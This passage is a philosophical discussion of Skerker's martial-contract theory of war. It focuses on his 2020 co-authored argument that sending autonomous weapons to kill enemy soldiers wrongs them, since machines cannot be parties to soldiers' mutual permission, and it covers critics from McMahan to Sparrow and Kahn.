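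The *Journal of Military Ethics* review (2022) suggests that "new theory" in the subtitle is probably publisher's hyperbole, which it says Skerker does not need. Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman defend a closely related theory in *War by Agreement*, which also bases the traditional rules on a contract. Their *Response to Five Critics* answers the objection that an aggressor breaks the contract by invading, arguing that it still binds both sides. Skerker may have an easier answer, because Marta's duty is ultimately to the people of Northland, and their government's misconduct does not obviously cancel what she owes them.

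### What a revisionist would still dispute

Even if Marta has ceded her right not to be attacked, the people of Southland have not given up their province. Erik is helping to destroy their political self-determination, one of the joint rights Skerker's argument starts from. Skerker can reply that Northland's government is taking the province and that Erik's own actions are different in kind. That reply depends on the argument about scale that Miller questions.

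Skerker and his co-authors also say that people should keep supporting a generally good institution when it pursues one unjust project, just as taxpayers should keep funding public schools despite one year's dubious curriculum. McMahan's article contains an answer, which is that the people who run an institution and benefit from it should bear the harm when it goes wrong, whereas the victims of an unjust invasion are outsiders. Skerker would presumably say that Southlanders benefit too, because their own soldiers have the same permission to fight. But on McMahan's view Marta already had that permission, since she was defending her country.

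The two also disagree about the value of obedience. McMahan thinks soldiers would rationally prefer a rule under which they fought only when they could reasonably believe their cause was just, because it would lead to fewer unjust wars. He points to the Israeli soldiers who refused to serve in Lebanon in 1982 and in the Occupied Territories twenty years later, with no apparent damage to the army's ability to defend the country. These cases are evidence against the claim that any refusal is disastrous, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if every soldier felt free to choose, since the refusers were small groups in an army that otherwise obeyed.

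Skerker's best argument is that no authority exists to decide which side is just. Almost every government claims to be defending itself, so both armies would invoke a rule that favoured defenders. A revisionist can agree that the law should therefore treat both sides equally, but deny that this shows anything about morality. Skerker thinks soldiers' moral duties must be workable in a world of separate states. This is plausible when the justice of a war is unclear, but less so when an invasion is flagrantly unjust, because a soldier can recognise that without an international court.

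Barry and Christie defend a position between the two. They think a soldier who is blameless for fighting on the unjust side may be the moral equal of his opponents. They support this with a 1962 New York case in which a man named Young saw two men struggling with a youth and tried to rescue him. The men were plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them suffered a broken leg. Young had acted well on the evidence he had, and it seems odd to say that his mistake made him liable to attack when the detectives were not. An indoctrinated North Korean conscript might be in a similar position. Erik would be too if his government had deceived him convincingly enough, but not if he knew why it wanted the province.

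## How did he come to write on autonomous weapons, and what does the paper argue?

Skerker wrote his 2020 paper on autonomous weapons systems (AWS) with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins. Purves and Jenkins had argued that machines cannot make moral judgments, and Skerker had separately developed a theory of what soldiers permit enemy soldiers to do to them. They combined these ideas to argue that soldiers can give that permission only to other moral agents, so an officer who sends a machine to kill enemy soldiers wrongs those soldiers.

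### Two lines of work

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons that they thought better technology could not remove. The first, as John Danaher explains in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), is that a machine follows programmed instructions, so it could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write moral judgment down as a complete list of principles. Many philosophers think this is impossible. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle the rules are, there will be cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong. The second objection is that people who kill in war should act for the right moral reasons, which a machine cannot do.

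Danaher doubted the first objection because a machine can infer principles from many sample cases without anyone writing them down. Most AI systems now learn roughly this way, so the objection looks weaker than it did in 2015.

Skerker came to a related question through surveillance. In *Moral Concerns with Cyberespionage* (2016), he asks whether a computer infringes people's privacy when it scans their messages for suspicious phrases. He thinks an infringement has three elements: someone collects a significant amount of information that the target would not ordinarily tell a stranger, the information is attached to a particular person, and a human being eventually learns it. The automated scan lacks all three. To defend the third element, he writes that boulders, machines and wild animals can harm people but not infringe their rights, because they cannot understand rights and duties and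 limit their actions accordingly.

That is very close to the central premise of the 2020 paper, but there, taking people out of the process makes killing more objectionable, whereas here it makes surveillance less so. The two conclusions are compatible because privacy protects people from being known by somebody, and a computer doesn't know anyone, while a soldier keeps his right not to be attacked until he cedes it to a person.

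No source records how Skerker met Purves and Jenkins, and the links between them are circumstantial. Bradley Strawser, their co-author in 2015, co-edited the volume that contains Skerker's chapter on surveillance. Skerker does not seem to have been part of the earlier debate. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, their main opponent, thanked Jenkins, Purves and Strawser for comments on *Robots and Respect*, but not Skerker. In the 2020 paper, Skerker and colleagues mention that one of them, presumably Skerker, has spent a career working with the US military and finds that service personnel overwhelmingly accept the moral equality of conventional enemies.

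### Who can receive a soldier's permission

Skerker and colleagues wanted a deontological objection to AWS, one that would count against the weapons even if they had the best possible results. They therefore imagine AWS that achieve a just cause with the fewest casualties among civilians and among soldiers on both sides. They set aside worries about whether a machine can recognise a surrender, because engineers might solve that problem.

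Skerker and his co-authors start from his view that enemy soldiers cede to each other the right not to be targeted, which they model as an agreement called the martial contract. They add the question of who can be a party to it. Whoever gains a permission in this way must be able to choose whether to use it. They conclude that only a duty-bearer can hold such a permission, meaning an agent who understands moral reasons and can restrain itself because of them.

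A duty-bearer needs the ordinary capacities for responsibility, such as acting on purpose, being free to refrain, and responding to reasons. It also needs moral maturity, which includes having interests of its own and judging when other people's rights should limit them. In the paper's example, a landlord may evict a tenant for unpaid rent but can decide to wait because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. A young boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences is obedient but not yet morally mature.

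The authors grant that a future autonomous weapon might behave exactly as a responsible soldier would. They deny that it could understand the rules of war as moral rules, because it could not appreciate the value of human life. A person comes to understand how much others value their lives by valuing his own. He knows that he will die, he has chosen some projects over others, and it hurts when they fail. A machine could log everything it did and still have no sense of its own history and no fear of death. They think this makes it less able to appreciate the value of life than a sociopath, who at least values his own.

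If soldiers cannot cede their right to a machine, an officer may not use one to target them. The authors compare the officer to a tax accountant. A client who lets her accountant see her financial documents has not permitted him to send them to another firm for assessment. Similarly, a business executive cannot hand his negotiating authority to his seven-year-old daughter.

The accountant example shows only that permission given to one person does not automatically pass to another. The second firm employs adults, and the client could have given them access, so the daughter is a closer analogy to an AWS. Neither example covers an accountant who runs the documents through tax software, which few clients would mind. Much of the argument depends on whether an AWS is more like the second firm or the software.

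In the invented war between Northland and Southland, Marta may shoot Erik as he advances, and he has no complaint against her. Suppose her commander instead sends an autonomous weapon system (AWS), which kills Erik without breaking any of the rules of war. According to the 2020 paper, the commander has wronged Erik, even though Erik was a legitimate target and the outcome is the same as if Marta had killed him. The commander would also wrong him by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic killers, none of whom the authors count as duty-bearers.

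Civilians have a similar complaint. They accept some risk of dying as a side effect of attacks, but only from people who will weigh their lives with proper reluctance. The authors maintain that a human officer and an AWS would be performing different actions even if they calculated the same number of acceptable civilian deaths and carried out the same attack.

### What happens to the older objections

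The 2015 argument about right reasons implies that replacing soldiers with machines might be an improvement if most soldiers kill out of hatred, since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Skerker and colleagues avoid this implication by requiring only the capacity to act for moral reasons. So a soldier who kills out of hatred, or a veteran who no longer feels much, can still be a party to the martial contract.

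This is an improvement, but a man who is shot gains little from his killer's ability to consider the matter if the killer never did. The authors could compare this to a trial. They cite Peter Asaro, who argues that due process includes the right to appeal to informed human understanding. A defendant might reasonably object to a machine's verdict even if a judge would have reached the same one. But a defendant can argue his case before a judge, while Erik usually has no chance to argue his to Marta.

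The account of maturity also fits some soldiers badly. The authors remark that teenagers are often reckless because they think they are invincible, and that people come to appreciate their mortality with age. Many recruits are eighteen or nineteen. The authors would presumably say that these recruits have the capacity even if they seldom use it, but that is a lower standard than their description suggests.

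They also use the martial contract to rework two of Sparrow's objections. In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that a state may wage war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought we could not justly hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible when an AWS killed someone. Purves and Jenkins had replied that if the machine never makes mistakes, it is unclear why anyone needs to be answerable for them. The 2020 paper argues that the lack of a responsible agent shows that the killer was not a duty-bearer, and so had no permission to kill. This preserves Sparrow's conclusion but makes his premise almost redundant, since the gap in responsibility is now a sign of the wrong rather than the reason for it.

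Sparrow's other objection concerns respect. Following Thomas Nagel, he argued that a just combatant must stand in an interpersonal relationship with the people he attacks, and that an AWS prevents this. Jenkins and Purves replied in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), arguing that the distinction between AWS and accepted weapons was illusory. Sparrow answered in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defending the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves.

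Skerker and colleagues do not accept that AWS belong in that category, because AWS need not cause gratuitous suffering as poison gas and napalm do. But they agree with Sparrow that the machine's inability to acknowledge its target's humanity matters. In their version of the argument, the officer shows disrespect by failing to treat enemy soldiers as equals who are owed a reciprocal relationship. Jenkins and Purves thus helped to draw the kind of distinction they had called illusory four years earlier, though on a different basis from Sparrow's.

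### Missiles and mines

Anyone who objects to AWS has to explain why the objection does not also rule out long-range weapons that most people accept. A missile officer on a submarine, for example, never sees the people he kills and may find it easy not to think about them. The authors reply that he still makes the targeting decision. He can grapple with what he is doing, and he knows that an enemy could attack him and his fellow citizens too. A soldier who fires a gun also chooses her target, whereas an AWS picks its target on its own.

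Landmines are a harder comparison. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while an autonomous mine might spare civilians and explode only under soldiers. Purves and colleagues had conceded that, although the autonomous mine would be an improvement in sparing civilians, their argument raised an objection to it that did not apply to the ordinary mine, because only the autonomous mine chooses whom to kill. The martial contract seems to have the same uncomfortable implication.

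### Tool or moral agent

A referee for the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* objected that autonomous weapons would not breach the martial contract, whether or not they were sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war. In the referee's view, a weapon that is not sophisticated enough is merely a tool with which the officer kills. One that is sophisticated enough must be able to weigh human lives, which makes it a moral agent to whom soldiers could cede their rights.

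Skerker and colleagues grant the point about unsophisticated weapons. To answer the rest, they distinguish three kinds of mistake that lead soldiers to break the rules:

- An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun.
- A practical mistake is judging correctly but acting badly, for example by reacting too slowly or missing from fatigue.
- A moral mistake is weighing the moral considerations wrongly even when the facts are clear.

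A machine can process more data and respond faster than a person, so it might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes. It could then follow the rules at least as well as human soldiers while lacking some of the capacities that moral agency requires.

This shows that a machine can obey the rules well without being a moral agent, but not that it is more than a very good tool. The argument Skerker and his co-authors make requires AWS to have an "intermediate status", with enough agency to target people but not enough to receive rights. Michael Robillard had denied that any such status exists. On his view, the machine only carries out conditional orders its designers programmed into it, so the designers are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and his co-authors reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who decide to use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise,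 they argue, an enemy could target an elderly engineer for an aircraft he had worked on thirty years before.

That is a good reason not to blame the engineer, but it leaves open whether to blame the officer. Suppose Marta's commander tells an AWS to attack armed Northland soldiers in one valley between noon and two o'clock. It seems natural to say that the commander killed the soldiers who were there, just as an artillery officer who shells a barracks kills whoever is inside. The authors say that the commander does not count as targeting them, because the machine selected them. But a homing missile already does a little selecting, and they do not say how much a weapon must do before the officer no longer counts as targeting.

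If machines cannot infringe rights, as Skerker wrote in 2016, the AWS cannot have wronged Erik. The commander must have wronged him by deploying it. This position is coherent, since someone who sets dogs on a man wrongs him even though the dogs do not.

### Consciousness and competence

Many objections to AWS weaken as the technology improves. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends AWS against critics who say the weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and describes them as a step towards less brutal warfare. Even if that is right, Erik's complaint remains. More capable weapons may strengthen it, because Skerker and his co-authors concede that a crude weapon is only a tool, and their objection applies only to machines good enough to follow the rules.

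The objection would not apply to a machine that really was a duty-bearer. The authors say that soldiers cede their rights to agents who can reason morally, not to human beings as such, so a machine could in principle qualify. They doubt that one will, mainly because they doubt that a machine could feel anything. They argue that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.

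Other philosophers have reached the same conclusion. Jenkins, Purves and Brian Talbot argued in 2017 that robots cannot have the mental capacities for moral agency because they have no conscious experience. Carissa Véliz (2021) calls algorithms "moral zombies" on similar grounds. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would answer that an agent needs only to recognise moral reasons and adjust its conduct to them, regardless of what it feels.

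The 2020 paper does little to persuade a functionalist. Skerker and his co-authors often say that they find it hard to conceive of a machine that understands morality, which is a weak argument. They also say that an AWS could not distinguish moral rules from the rules of a game or rules for matching shirts and ties. Language models can now sort such rules and explain the difference in words. Skerker and his co-authors would reply that this is not understanding. They may be right, but then no behaviour could show that a machine had become a duty-bearer, so progress in AI performance can neither refute nor confirm their view.

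### How much the objection counts

The authors take no stand on whether their objection outweighs the good that AWS might do. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher imagined a human soldier with sound moral judgment who selects an inappropriate target 20% of the time, and an AWS with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. In a hundred attacks, the machine would wrongly attack five targets instead of twenty, but on the 2020 view it has no permission to attack the other ninety-five either. Choosing between them requires knowing how bad it is for a machine to kill a legitimate target, compared with anyone killing a civilian, which the authors leave open.

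In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) argues that an AWS shows basic respect for human dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would, by attacking only when militarily necessary, sparing civilians and minimising incidental harm. In one of his cases, an officer fighting a just war can capture a position using either soldiers who she believes will attack civilians or AWS that distinguish civilians accurately. Kahn judges that she may use the AWS because protecting civilians matters more, even if using the AWS expresses contempt for enemy soldiers. He admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically", but it is hard to justify to the civilians putting them at risk so that a human being can shoot the soldiers.

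An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also argues from the lack of reciprocity between humans and machines, but its author accepts a total ban. The author admits that the ban would be hard to defend if autonomous weapons reduced casualties by even 10%, but replies that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy, which armies can change without robots.

Some scholars think such comparisons are unhelpful. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic criticise Kevin Jon Heller's more favourable view of AWS. Heller quotes them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) as saying that a "side-by-side comparison is not productive", and objects to scholars who simply refuse to compare humans with machines. Skerker and his co-authors can accept the comparison and still argue that it leaves out something important.

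Direct criticism of the 2020 paper is scarce. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, cites it only in passing, among work that more or less modifies or reinforces established positions. His main subject is the public aversion that the paper is meant to explain, and he finds the evidence for it weak. In a 2013 survey, 55% of respondents opposed weapons that fire without human involvement, but the survey didn't include a question about their reasons. In a 2021 survey that did, about two-thirds of opponents chose the answer that machines should not be allowed to kill. Dean estimates that perhaps 40% of all respondents feel some unease or revulsion.

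Neither survey shows that people object because of anything like a martial contract. The authors call this explanation a suspicion, and one of them does not find being killed by a robot more repugnant than being killed by a terrorist. Researchers could test the suspicion by checking whether people who reject the moral equality of combatants are less troubled by autonomous weapons.

Not all the authors accept moral equality. They say this does not matter, because people who believe in it may feel the aversion whether or not it is true. That belief could explain the aversion, but a moral objection needs a true premise. If Jeff McMahan is right, Erik lost his right not to be attacked when he joined an unjust invasion. Marta's commander then needs no permission from him, and he has no complaint under the martial contract when she sends a machine. The same may be true of terrorists, who forfeit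 their rights by attacking people and are not parties to the contract.

The 2020 paper gives governments considering rules on autonomous weapons a reason to require that a person choose each human target. It gives no reason to restrict systems that shoot down missiles, unless those systems also endanger people, and it leaves open whether governments should give up a weapon that would save many civilians.
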